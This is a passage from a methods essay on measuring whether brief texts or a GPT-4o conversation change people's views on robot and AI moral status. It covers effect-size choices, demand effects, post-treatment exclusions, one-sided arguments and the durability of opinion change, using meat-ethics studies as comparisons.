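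Lakens describes a long-running disagreement about d_z. Some methodologists think it overestimates the effect, because a high correlation makes an effect easier to detect without making it bigger. Others consider differences between people irrelevant when the hypothesis is about change within a person. Lakens considers d_z defensible in some situations and recommends it for calculating sample sizes, but generally prefers standardizing by the average standard deviation when results will be compared across studies.

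A reader who has only d_z can convert it by multiplying by √(2(1 − r)) if r is known. If r is unknown, the result can be considerably uncertain. A d_z of 0.60 converts to 0.60 if r is 0.5 but to 0.27 if r is 0.9.

Correcting for small samples is also harder with paired answers, because the unbiased estimate and its confidence interval depend on the correlation in the population, which researchers can only estimate (Fitts, 2022, *Point and interval estimates for a standardized mean difference in paired-samples designs*). With hundreds of participants, the effect on the estimate itself is negligible.

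### Adding a control group

With a control group, the numerator is the treated group's average change minus the control group's. Morris (2008), in *Estimating Effect Sizes From Pretest-Posttest-Control Group Designs*, compared three ways to standardise this difference and favoured dividing by the pooled standard deviation of the two groups' first answers:

g = J × [(treated after − treated before) − (control after − control before)] / pooled SD before

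In the earlier invented example, card readers rose by 0.40 points and readers of a text about gardening by 0.15. If the first answers had a pooled standard deviation of 1.25, g would be 0.25/1.25 = 0.20. The calculation doesn't involve r, but the standard error does. A page of documentation for metafor, a software package for combining studies, applies Morris's method to five training experiments. metafor's *Morris (2008)* uses this approximation:

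SE = √[2(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) + g²/(2(n₁ + n₂))]

With 200 people in each group, the invented result could be inconclusive or fairly precise, depending on r.

| r | 95% confidence interval for g = 0.20 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 to 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.05 to 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 to 0.29 |

Researchers seldom publish r. Gnambs and Schroeders (2024), in *Accuracy and precision of fixed and random effects in meta-analyses*, report that it is not unusual for a meta-analysis to include no study that gives it. Meta-analysts therefore assume a value such as 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7, although in one body of research on training the average correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.82, depending on the type of training effect. In Gnambs and Schroeders's simulations, assuming 0.8 worked well for estimating the average effect across studies but slightly distorted estimates of how much effects varied between them. The metafor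 page advises trying several values to see whether the conclusion changes. Researchers running a new study can make this guesswork unnecessary by publishing r for each group, along with the averages and standard deviations from both rounds of questions.

Instead of pooling, one can divide each group's change by that group's own pretest standard deviation and then subtract one result from the other. This avoids assuming that the groups are equally varied in the wider population, but the estimate is unstable in small samples. In one of the five training experiments, with nine people per group, the pretest standard deviations were 0.1 and 0.2, and the effect is 1.81 with separate divisors but 1.20 with a pooled one. Random assignment makes equal variation a reasonable assumption, because both groups are drawn from the same set of people and have not yet read anything at the pretest. Pooling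 therefore suits most experiments on robot rights.

When a researcher uses regression to adjust for first answers, Hedges' g still divides the adjusted difference between the groups by the ordinary standard deviation, not by the standard deviation left after the adjustment. If first and later answers correlate at r = 0.7, the leftover standard deviation is about 0.71 times the original, so using it would inflate the effect by 40%.

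### The GPT-4o result with an ordinary divisor

The effect sizes in the GPT-4o study are based on changes in ratings, so they are similar to d_z. A second version can be calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. For harm to digital humans, the standard deviations were 36.1 before the conversation and 39.0 after it, which average 37.55. Dividing the average change of 12.5 by 37.55 gives 0.33.

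| Rating | Change in points | Average SD | Reported effect | Change divided by average SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital humans: badness of harm | 12.5 | 37.6 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Digital humans: capacity to suffer | 10.0 | 36.8 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Digital humans: intelligence | 3.7 | 25.3 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Chimpanzees: badness of harm | 3.7 | 20.6 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Chimpanzees: capacity to suffer | 2.7 | 16.9 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
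| Chimpanzees: intelligence | 7.3 | 24.6 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

The choice of divisor changes how the effects compare with each other, as well as their size. In the reported figures, GPT-4o changed views about harming digital humans far more than views about chimpanzees' intelligence (0.59 against 0.37). Dividing by the ordinary spread of opinion instead makes the two effects almost the same (0.33 against 0.30).

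Unlike the reported figures, the recomputed ones include any change that would have happened without the conversation. Morris's formula would correct for this, but it requires the comparison group's averages, which are unpublished. If that group also became more concerned about digital humans, the correct figure is below 0.33.

If the comparison group didn't change on average and both groups' changes varied equally, an effect of 0.59 implies that the changes had a standard deviation of 12.5/0.59 = 21.2 points, which gives a rough estimate of 0.84 for r. The correlation was probably this high partly because participants could revise their original ratings, which removes much of the random variation between two answers. If a study hid the original ratings, the changes would vary more, so it could report a smaller effect even if its intervention persuaded people just as much.

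### Finding the divisor in the 2020 experiment

Lima and colleagues reported Hedges' g and average changes in points but no standard deviations. Apart from a negligible correction, g is the change divided by the standardiser, so dividing the change by g recovers the standardiser.

| Result | Change in points | g | Implied divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven rights, non-human text | 0.408 | 0.440 | 0.93 |
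| All eleven rights, normative text | 0.135 | 0.143 | 0.94 |
| All eleven rights, human text | 0.128 | 0.127 | 1.01 |
| Contracts, non-human text | 0.582 | 0.442 | 1.32 |
| Suing and being sued, non-human text | 0.598 | 0.439 | 1.36 |
| Assets, non-human text | 0.546 | 0.421 | 1.30 |
| Assets, descriptive text | 0.341 | 0.264 | 1.29 |

The divisors of about 1.3 for single rights could plausibly be standard deviations of the answers. The scale runs from −2 to 2, and answers split evenly among its five options would have a standard deviation of 1.41. But the divisors could also be standard deviations of the changes in answers, since the two are equal when the correlation between answers before and after the intervention (r) is 0.5.

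The figure of 0.93 for the average over the eleven rights is more informative. If it were the standard deviation of changes, that average would have risen by more than 1.3 points or fallen by more than 0.5 for roughly a third of the people who read the non-human text. Changes that large in both directions are hard to believe after about a minute and a half of reading.

The share of initial opponents who became supporters, 16.61%, also suggests that the divisors are standard deviations of people's answers. Suppose participants' averages followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.93, centred on −0.65 before reading and −0.42 after. About 24% of opponents would have switched if the changes also had a standard deviation of 0.93, compared with about 18% if r was 0.8, which makes the changes less varied. The second figure is closer to 16.61%, so r for the eleven-right average was probably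 about 0.8.

This makes the cards and the chatbot easier to compare. The reported figures suggest that GPT-4o (0.59) was more persuasive than the non-human text (0.44). The order reverses if both are measured against the spread of answers, with 0.44 for the text and 0.33 for GPT-4o. It also reverses if both are measured against the spread of changes, because an r of 0.8 would raise the text's figure to about 0.7, above GPT-4o's 0.59. Morris and DeShon (2002) list a common metric among the conditions for combining results from different designs. Another is that the studies estimate the same effect, and these two did not, because one asked about legal rights for robots and the other about harm to simulated people.

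Small differences between the standard deviations used as divisors can also distort comparisons within a study. The normative text changed the overall average by 5% more than the human text did (0.135 against 0.128), but its g was 13% higher (0.143 against 0.127) because its readers' answers happened to vary less. The statistician Gene Glass recommended always using the control group's standard deviation to prevent this. Hedges replied that pooling gives a more precise estimate when the two groups are equally varied in the population. With four texts and no control group, one standard deviation pooled across all the groups would address both concerns.

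The most important contrast in the 2020 experiment is between the non-human and human texts. Subtracting the two published values of g gives 0.31 for this contrast. Dividing the difference of 0.28 points by a pooled standard deviation of about 0.97 gives 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.19 to 0.38 if r is 0.8.

### Why an average of several items gives a larger g

Among readers of the descriptive text, opinion changed most on the right to hold assets, with a g of 0.264, but the g for all eleven rights together was higher, at 0.278. In points, the average change across the eleven rights was smaller than the change on assets (about 0.27 against 0.341). The overall g was still higher because averages over eleven answers vary less from person to person than single answers do.

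If k items have the same standard deviation and an average correlation of ρ with one another, the standard deviation of their average is

SD of one item × √[(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k]

The 2020 figures fit a typical item standard deviation of 1.33 and a ρ of about 0.45. The square root is then 0.71, so averaging the items shrinks the divisor by 29% and raises g by 41%. A change of 0.27 points would give a g of 0.20 for a typical single item and about 0.28 for the average.

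Hedges reached the same result from the theory of measurement error. Random error widens the spread of answers without changing the average difference, so it multiplies the true effect by the square root of the measure's reliability, which is the share of variation that isn't error. If all eleven items measured one general attitude, a single item would have a reliability of about 0.45 and their average about 0.90. The ratio of the square roots is again 1.41. Hedges corrects for this error by dividing g by the square root of the reliability. This raises g by only 4% at a reliability of 0.92, the figure for the six-item Substratism Scale, but by 49% at 0.45.

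The correction assumes that everything specific to one item is noise, but averaging also removes real differences between opinions about different rights. For example, people who answer carefully may want to protect robots from cruelty but oppose letting them sign contracts.

An effect size can also be too large when the material overlaps with the questions. Hedges showed that an effect may come out too high or too low when a test partly measures something other than its intended subject and the treatment also affects that other thing. If some readers of the non-human text simply recognised suing and contracts from the cards, the values of 0.439 and 0.442 for these rights overstate the change in their attitudes.

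A g from a single question should therefore be treated separately from a g from a long scale. If two texts were equally persuasive, but one was tested with a single item and the other with an eleven-item average like the one from 2020, the second could appear 41% more effective.

### What counts as a large effect

The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested calling a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lakens describes these values as arbitrary and sees no reason to use them unless a finding is too new to compare with anything else. An intervention that reliably reduced suicides by only 0.1 standard deviations could matter a great deal.

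Lima and colleagues set the threshold for a moderate effect at 0.3 and described the non-human text's effect of 0.440 as "moderate to high". By Cohen's benchmarks, 0.440 is below medium. Neither label adds information to the number, and readers of a headline that gives only the label can't tell which convention the researchers used.

Lakens suggests converting the effect size into something more intuitive, the probability that a randomly chosen person from one group scores higher than a randomly chosen person from the other. If answers in both groups follow bell curves with equal spread, this probability depends only on d, and 50% means no effect. The lectures' effect of 1.26 on belief corresponds to an 81% chance that someone who heard the case for robot minds believes in them more than someone who heard the case against. The non-human text's effect of 0.440 corresponds to a 62% chance that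 one person's average after reading is higher than a different person's average before. For the human text's effect of 0.127, the chance is 54%.

Comparing an effect with others from the same field is also more informative than labeling it small, medium or large. In the 2020 experiment, for example, the best text changed support for contracts about as much as rewording the question did.

Readers who know the scale can interpret a change in points without a benchmark. For a yes-or-no outcome, they can interpret percentages in the same way. The pro-robot organisation was chosen by 50% of participants after one lecture and 40% after the other, a difference of 10 percentage points. Assuming equal group sizes, the 95% confidence interval for this difference is about −4 to 24 points.

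### Treating five-point answers as numbers

Calculating g from agreement ratings assumes that the steps between answers are equal. Coding the options from −2 to 2 makes the step from "strongly disagree" to "somewhat disagree" count as much as the step from "neither agree nor disagree" to "somewhat agree". Strictly, the answers are *ordinal*, meaning their order is known but the distances between them are not.

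The ranking of two texts can depend on those distances. Suppose one text moves 40 of 100 readers from "strongly disagree" to "somewhat disagree", and another moves 30 of 100 from "neither" to "somewhat agree". If the steps are equal, the first text produces the larger average change, 0.40 against 0.30. If becoming a supporter is twice as big a step as softening one's opposition, the second text does, with 0.60 against 0.40.

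Liddell and Kruschke, in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, argue that averaging such answers can misrepresent the data, and that no check based on the averages can reliably detect when this happens. They recommend *ordered-probit* models, which assume that each person has an underlying attitude on a continuous scale and that four cut points divide the scale into the five answers. The analyst estimates the cut points and the average and spread of the attitude from the data, then measures the effect on the attitude itself. *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology*, a tutorial with software examples, also warns that treating ordinal answers as numbers can distort effect sizes.

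An invented case that resembles the 2020 answers about assets shows how this can happen. Suppose that underlying attitudes follow a bell curve and that the cut points between answers lie 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 standard deviations above its centre. Half of the participants then answer "strongly disagree", and the average answer is −0.97, with a standard deviation of 1.27. Now suppose that a text widens the spread of attitudes by 30% without changing their average. Most people who become more hostile were already at "strongly disagree" and can't go any lower, while people who become friendlier move up the scale. The average answer rises to −0.80, which gives an apparent effect of 0.13, about as large as the overall effect of the weakest text in the 2020 experiment.

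Other methodologists defend averages as a good enough approximation when a question has at least five options. If a text in the same invented case made everyone's attitude friendlier by 0.25 standard deviations, treating the answers as numbers would give a close estimate of 0.23. The approximation is riskier when a text divides its readers, as an argument about robot rights might easily do.

Averaging eleven items doesn't remove the problem, because participants opposed ten of the eleven rights and the floor of the scale would push all ten averages in the same direction. A 100-point slider has finer steps but still has a floor and a ceiling, and many participants in the GPT-4o study chose ratings near one end or the other. Researchers can publish how many people chose each answer before and after the material, so that readers can fit an ordinal model and check whether the result holds.

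## Checking whether the change is real and whether it lasts

A correctly calculated effect size can still measure something other than a change of mind. Participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, or the researchers may have excluded people who were not persuaded. Even participants who did change their minds may have done so only because they heard one side, and may have changed back by the following week.

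### Answers meant to please the researchers

Participants in the 2020 experiment could easily have guessed its purpose, because they rated the same eleven rights before and after reading about legal personhood. Some might have raised a few answers by a step to be helpful, or because they worried about getting paid, even if their opinion of robots hadn't improved. Researchers call this a *demand effect*.

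Lima and colleagues considered this possibility and gave two reasons for thinking it had made little difference. Participants spent an average of 97.5 seconds on the cards, long enough to digest them. Support also rose for all eleven rights, whereas the researchers thought participants' expectations would have moved answers in inconsistent directions.

The argument from consistency works only if participants had no idea which answers the researchers wanted. All four texts leaned towards robot rights, so nearly everyone who guessed the study's purpose would have guessed the same one and raised their answers, and this demand effect would also produce a consistent rise. The argument from reading time is no better, because participants who spend longer on the cards also have longer to work out what the cards are for.

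The 2020 data contain better evidence against a demand effect. Someone trying to please the researchers could easily have raised their support for protecting robots from cruelty, but the average for that right rose by only 0.04 points. Answers also rose by 0.28 points more after the non-human text than after the human text, although both groups rated the same rights twice. Neither result rules out a demand effect, because participants may have thought that the researchers cared only about the kinds of rights shown on the cards, and a text about companies that sue and sign contracts makes the desired answer more obvious than a text about slavery does.

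The control group might read a text that seems as friendly to robots as the one on legal personhood but doesn't mention personhood, such as an account of how useful robots are in factories. If support rose equally after both texts, the facts about personhood would not be responsible. A control text about gardening could not separate the effect of those facts from the effect of wanting to please the researchers, because its readers would have no reason to think that the researchers wanted more support for robots.

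### How large demand effects usually are

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested whether participants change their answers to confirm what researchers expect. In five online surveys with more than 12,000 participants, they repeated five well-known experiments and told randomly chosen participants what the researchers expected to find. In one experiment, participants decided whether the United States should attack a country that was developing nuclear weapons, and the researchers varied whether the country was a democracy. If participants were trying to confirm the hypothesis, the effect of democracy should have been larger among those who knew it. Knowing the hypothesis did not increase the effects in this experiment or the others.

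Some participants were also offered 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. On MTurk, where Lima and colleagues recruited their main sample, the offer increased the effect of democracy by 14 percentage points. It made no detectable difference among participants from the survey firm Qualtrics. MTurk workers can apparently produce a demand effect when they have an incentive, but they usually don't without one.

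Another explanation, relayed in the blog post *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), is that demand effects seem so small because many participants weren't paying attention. Without any help, 33% picked the correct hypothesis from a list afterwards. In the first two surveys, telling participants the hypothesis raised that share by only 10 to 22 percentage points. If this explanation is right, inattention gave the 2020 study less protection against demand effects, because its survey made participants reread the cards if they missed the main point.

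Even a small demand effect could explain the weakest results in this field. Mummolo and Peterson found that people who had guessed the purpose of one experiment showed a slightly larger effect in the next, though the difference was not statistically significant. Taking that difference at face value, they calculated that demand might inflate an average effect by two or three percentage points. Three percentage points would be 0.12 points on the five-point scale used in 2020, which is nearly all of the change after either the human text (0.128) or the normative text (0.135).

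de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, reached a similar figure by another route. They deliberately changed participants' beliefs about what the researchers wanted in 11 classic tasks and estimated bounds on the effect of demand that averaged 0.13 standard deviations. That is about as large as the effects of the human and normative texts. The non-human text's effect of 0.440 is more than three times as large, so a typical demand effect could explain only part of it.

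These figures may be too low for studies of robot rights. Most of Mummolo and Peterson's participants saw one version of an experiment and had to imagine the others. Participants in a before-and-after study see the whole comparison and know which answers would count as a change. But answering twice may also shrink the effect, as it did in Jordan and colleagues' experiments. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* points out that Clifford and colleagues' more reassuring findings came from relatively professional survey-takers.

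Another reason for caution is that the questions are unfamiliar. Many people have opinions about war and welfare that they would be reluctant to misreport, but someone who has never wondered whether a robot should have a nationality can give the answer the researchers seem to want without misreporting an opinion. Mummolo and Peterson acknowledge that some topics may be especially vulnerable to this problem, and none of their experiments concerned AI.

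A researcher could measure the problem by adapting one of their methods. Before reading the cards, a random third of participants would be told that the researchers expect the cards to increase support for robot rights. Another third would be told that the researchers expect support to fall, with a plausible reason, and the rest would be told nothing about expectations. If support rose by 0.50, 0.30 and 0.40 points respectively, knowing the researchers' expectations would have moved answers by about 0.10 points in either direction. The study would also need to ask whether participants noticed the stated expectation, since a null result from people who missed it would not show that expectations have no effect.

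Simpler precautions may be enough in many studies. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson review the evidence in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and conclude that good design normally deals with the problem. A study of robot rights could mix the robot questions with questions on other subjects, or send the second questionnaire later under another researcher's name.

### Removing people after they have read the material

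Researchers often discard participants who fail an attention check or take too long. Doing this after participants have seen the material can undo the random assignment, because different materials may cause different kinds of people to fail.

Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show the danger with an experiment on 1,234 MTurk workers. Everyone read a short biography of Allison Eid, a Colorado Supreme Court justice. For a random half, the biography added that Donald Trump had named Eid as a possible US Supreme Court nominee. Participants then rated on a four-point scale how likely they would be to vote to keep Eid in office, and placed Eid on a liberal-to-conservative scale.

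| Participants analysed | Estimated effect of mentioning Trump |
|---|---|
| Everyone who answered | −0.21 |
| Those who placed Eid close to their own politics | +0.26 |
| Those who placed Eid further away | −0.46 |

Only the estimate for all participants is trustworthy. Mentioning Trump made Eid seem more conservative, so the people who felt close to Eid after reading about Trump were more conservative than those who felt close without doing so. The positive estimate from comparing these two groups could therefore reflect the difference between conservatives and moderates instead of any effect of the biography.

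This kind of mistake is common. Montgomery and colleagues reviewed 75 articles reporting experiments in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014. In 35 of them, the researchers selected participants or adjusted their results using something measured after the treatment.

Lima and colleagues discarded participants who failed the question about their text more than once, and those who spent over five minutes on the cards. (They also removed duplicate internet addresses.) The time limit removed 5% of the data and was meant to exclude people who had looked up more information or taken a break. Who gets excluded under both rules depends on which text they read. Each text had its own question, and some questions may have been harder than others. A participant hostile to robot rights might also have resisted the answer that a legal person need not be human, but accepted the answer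 that scholars disagree.

The remaining groups ranged from 286 to 382 people, which would fit such a pattern. The researchers opened the task to at most 1,700 people and analysed 1,270. If all 1,700 places filled and the software assigned 425 people to each text, the exclusions would have removed 28% of those who read the non-human text but only 10% of those who read the human text.

Under that assumption, we can estimate how much the exclusions might matter. If the removed participants had not changed their views, the difference between the two texts would be 0.18 points among all participants, compared with the reported 0.28. If those removed from the human group had not changed, those removed from the non-human group would have had to become less supportive by an average of 0.64 points to erase the difference. Uneven exclusions could therefore have exaggerated the difference, but they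 probably didn't create it.

A more cautious method is to calculate *extreme value bounds* by filling in the missing answers with the most extreme ones possible in each direction. If the removed participants started at the overall average of −0.65, the difference between the texts could be anywhere from −0.47 to 1.06 points. These bounds require few assumptions, but they narrow down the difference very little when so many people are missing.

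Lima and colleagues discarded participants only after they had completed the survey, so they could compare everyone assigned to each text, whether or not they passed the attention check, without needing bounds. This comparison keeps the randomly assigned groups intact. It gives the effect of *offering* people a text, which will usually be smaller than the effect on attentive readers. In a new study, the researcher can screen for attention before assigning anyone to a text. If participants quit before the second set of questions, the researcher can try to contact a random sample of them and collect the missing answers.

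The same reasoning applies to the finding that people with warmer feelings about robots changed their views more, since the researchers measured those feelings after showing the cards. Asking about feelings first would avoid the problem but could make people read the cards differently. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) analyses this trade-off formally. Asking about feelings in a separate survey some days earlier should reduce both risks, though some participants won't return for the main study.

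### Hearing only one side

People who hear only arguments for robot rights may sincerely change their minds, then change them back after hearing counterarguments. Lima and colleagues called for a test of opposing arguments, which could show how often this happens.

Such a test needs four randomly assigned groups. One would read the existing cards about companies and the Whanganui River. Another would read equally long and factual cards about the risks, such as owners using robots to avoid liability. A third would read both sets in random order, and the fourth would read an unrelated text. The table gives two invented patterns of results, in scale points relative to the group that read the unrelated text.

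| Cards | People follow whatever they read | The cards in favour correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| In favour only | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Against only | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| Both | 0.00 | +0.20 |

The cards in favour of robot rights have the same effect in both columns, so researchers who used only those cards could not distinguish the two patterns. In the left column, people have weak opinions and shift toward whichever side the cards support. In the right column, learning that legal persons need not be human removes an objection, and reading about the risks does little to restore it. The right-hand pattern could also appear because the cards against robot rights were weak. To guard against this, researchers could ask opponents of robot rights to write those cards and have other people rate the strength of both sets.

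The best evidence on one-sided teaching comes from research on teaching the ethics of eating meat. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) studied four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. About half of the students read an article arguing that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, and the others read one arguing that people should give to charity instead of buying luxuries. Teaching assistants then led 50-minute discussions in which they presented both sides. About a week later, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity.

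The difference remained after a discussion of the objections, which suggests that a moral argument can change opinions even when people also hear objections to it. But all the teaching assistants for the meat classes were vegetarians, and they knew what the researchers were testing. A follow-up study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023), included assistants with a variety of diets. Agreement rose from 37% before the class to 54% after it. Even students whose assistant told them he or she wasn't a vegetarian became more critical of eating meat.

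One-sided reading does not always persuade. In the 2020 study, students who had read an article against luxuries were no more likely to condemn luxury spending than students who had read about meat. They were also slightly less likely to say they planned to avoid it, by 0.25 standard deviations. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that the article may have backfired or made students realise how much they would have to give up. The result is also some evidence against a demand effect, since students who wanted to please would have agreed with this article too.

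### Whether new opinions last

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a study that changed people's views on the moral status of robots or AI with a brief intervention and then asked the same people again days or weeks later. Such a follow-up was planned for the GPT-4o study of digital humans, partly because the researchers suspected that demand effects explained some of their result.

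A follow-up would help with that problem but not solve it. Participants who still gave friendlier answers a month later might remember what they had said, or guess the study's purpose again. If the change had faded, it could still have been sincere, because people also forget what they have learned.

Follow-ups also need large samples. Suppose that some cards raise support by 0.25 standard deviations and that half of that effect remains after a month. Detecting the remaining 0.125 standard deviations would take about 510 people per group if first and last answers correlate at 0.7. In the chatbot experiment on transgender rights, only 40% of participants completed the second survey one week later. At that response rate, the researcher would need to start with about 1,280 people per group.

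Research on meat eating suggests that short lessons can have lasting effects, though the results vary. Schwitzgebel and colleagues obtained receipts for 13,642 purchases that 495 of their students made with campus cards. The table covers purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be meals than snacks.

| Topic of the class | Contained meat before the class | Contained meat after the class |
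|---|---|---|
| Eating meat | 51.6% | 45.3% |
| Giving to charity | 51.6% | 51.9% |

The effect showed no sign of fading over several weeks, although the researchers had limited statistical power to detect a decline. In the first two weeks after the class, 47% of the meat group's larger purchases contained meat, compared with 45% over the whole period afterward. The follow-up study was meant to track students for a year or more, but the COVID-19 pandemic closed the campus restaurants.

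Two analyses of a lesson on meat and climate change disagree about whether its effect lasted. According to Schwitzgebel and colleagues, Jalil and colleagues reported in 2020 that economics students reduced the share of their meals containing meat from about 58% to 54%, then slowly returned to about their old level by the end of the year. *Low-Cost Climate-Change Informational Intervention Reduces Meat Consumption Among Students for 3 Years* (2023), by the same team, reports a reduction of 5.6 percentage points with no sign of reversal over three years. The control group in the 2020 analysis bought more meat even before the lesson, at around 65% to 67% of meals, so the estimated size of the lasting effect may depend on how an analysis adjusts for that difference.

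### Whether people act on their new opinions

In studies of robots and AI, researchers have recorded behaviour that required little or no sacrifice from participants. After a professor's lecture, participants chose which organisation would receive a dollar from the researchers, so they gave up none of their own money. Signing a petition for the robot Charlie, or hesitating before hitting a toy robot, took only a few seconds.

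In the meat studies, by contrast, students gave up food they presumably liked, and they didn't know that anyone would examine their receipts. Schwitzgebel had predicted that the class would not detectably change what students bought, while Cokelet and Singer had predicted that it would. The results favoured Cokelet and Singer, with some qualifications. The researchers had not preregistered the analysis of receipts, because they got access to the receipts only later, and they could not assign all the students at random. They had also sent students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, and among the third who used one, 10% of each group chose a meal without meat.

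The follow-up study found a similar fall, from 51% to 42% of larger purchases, while purchases in a comparison group stayed constant. But the researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students who took the class. They also didn't randomly assign students to study meat ethics, and instead compared those who took the class with other students who had neighbouring ID numbers.

In the 2020 study, students' opinions only weakly predicted their purchases. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical correlated at only −0.13 with the share of a student's purchases that contained meat, and even the stated intention to choose other food correlated at only −0.22. Meat purchases fell because many students ate slightly less meat. Only one student seemed to have become a vegetarian after the class.

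*Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021) tested a 20-minute documentary in three randomised experiments. The documentary greatly increased people's intentions to eat less meat but did not change what they ate. Since even a very large change in intentions may not change behaviour, a rise of 0.4 points in agreement with robot rights is weak evidence that anyone will act differently. Mathur and colleagues recommend keeping participants unaware of a study's purpose.

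A few cards about robots will probably have smaller effects than a class about meat. People on MTurk read the cards alone, while the students read a ten-page article and discussed it for 50 minutes with an instructor and classmates, whose reactions may have mattered as much as the arguments. At the end of the classes in the follow-up study, for example, 39% of students anonymously pledged to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, but the share in individual classes ranged from 5% to 79%. One assistant reported that a student stood up and announced they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

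Students also choose what to eat several times a day, and each meal can remind them of the argument, but few people regularly face a choice that affects whether a robot can own property. Many of the students had probably heard arguments for vegetarianism before, and some may already have been considering it. People who are new to the question of robot rights might change their answers more easily, but that change might have less effect on what they do.

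A study of robot rights could still include a choice that costs participants money. At the end of the survey, participants could receive a two-dollar bonus and decide how much of it to give to an organisation that campaigns for the welfare of AI systems. The description would have to make clear that the organisation is concerned with the AI systems' own interests, so that people who merely like technology would have no special reason to donate. Offering the same choice a month later, in what appears to be an unrelated survey, would test whether the change had lasted and whether people would pay to act on it.
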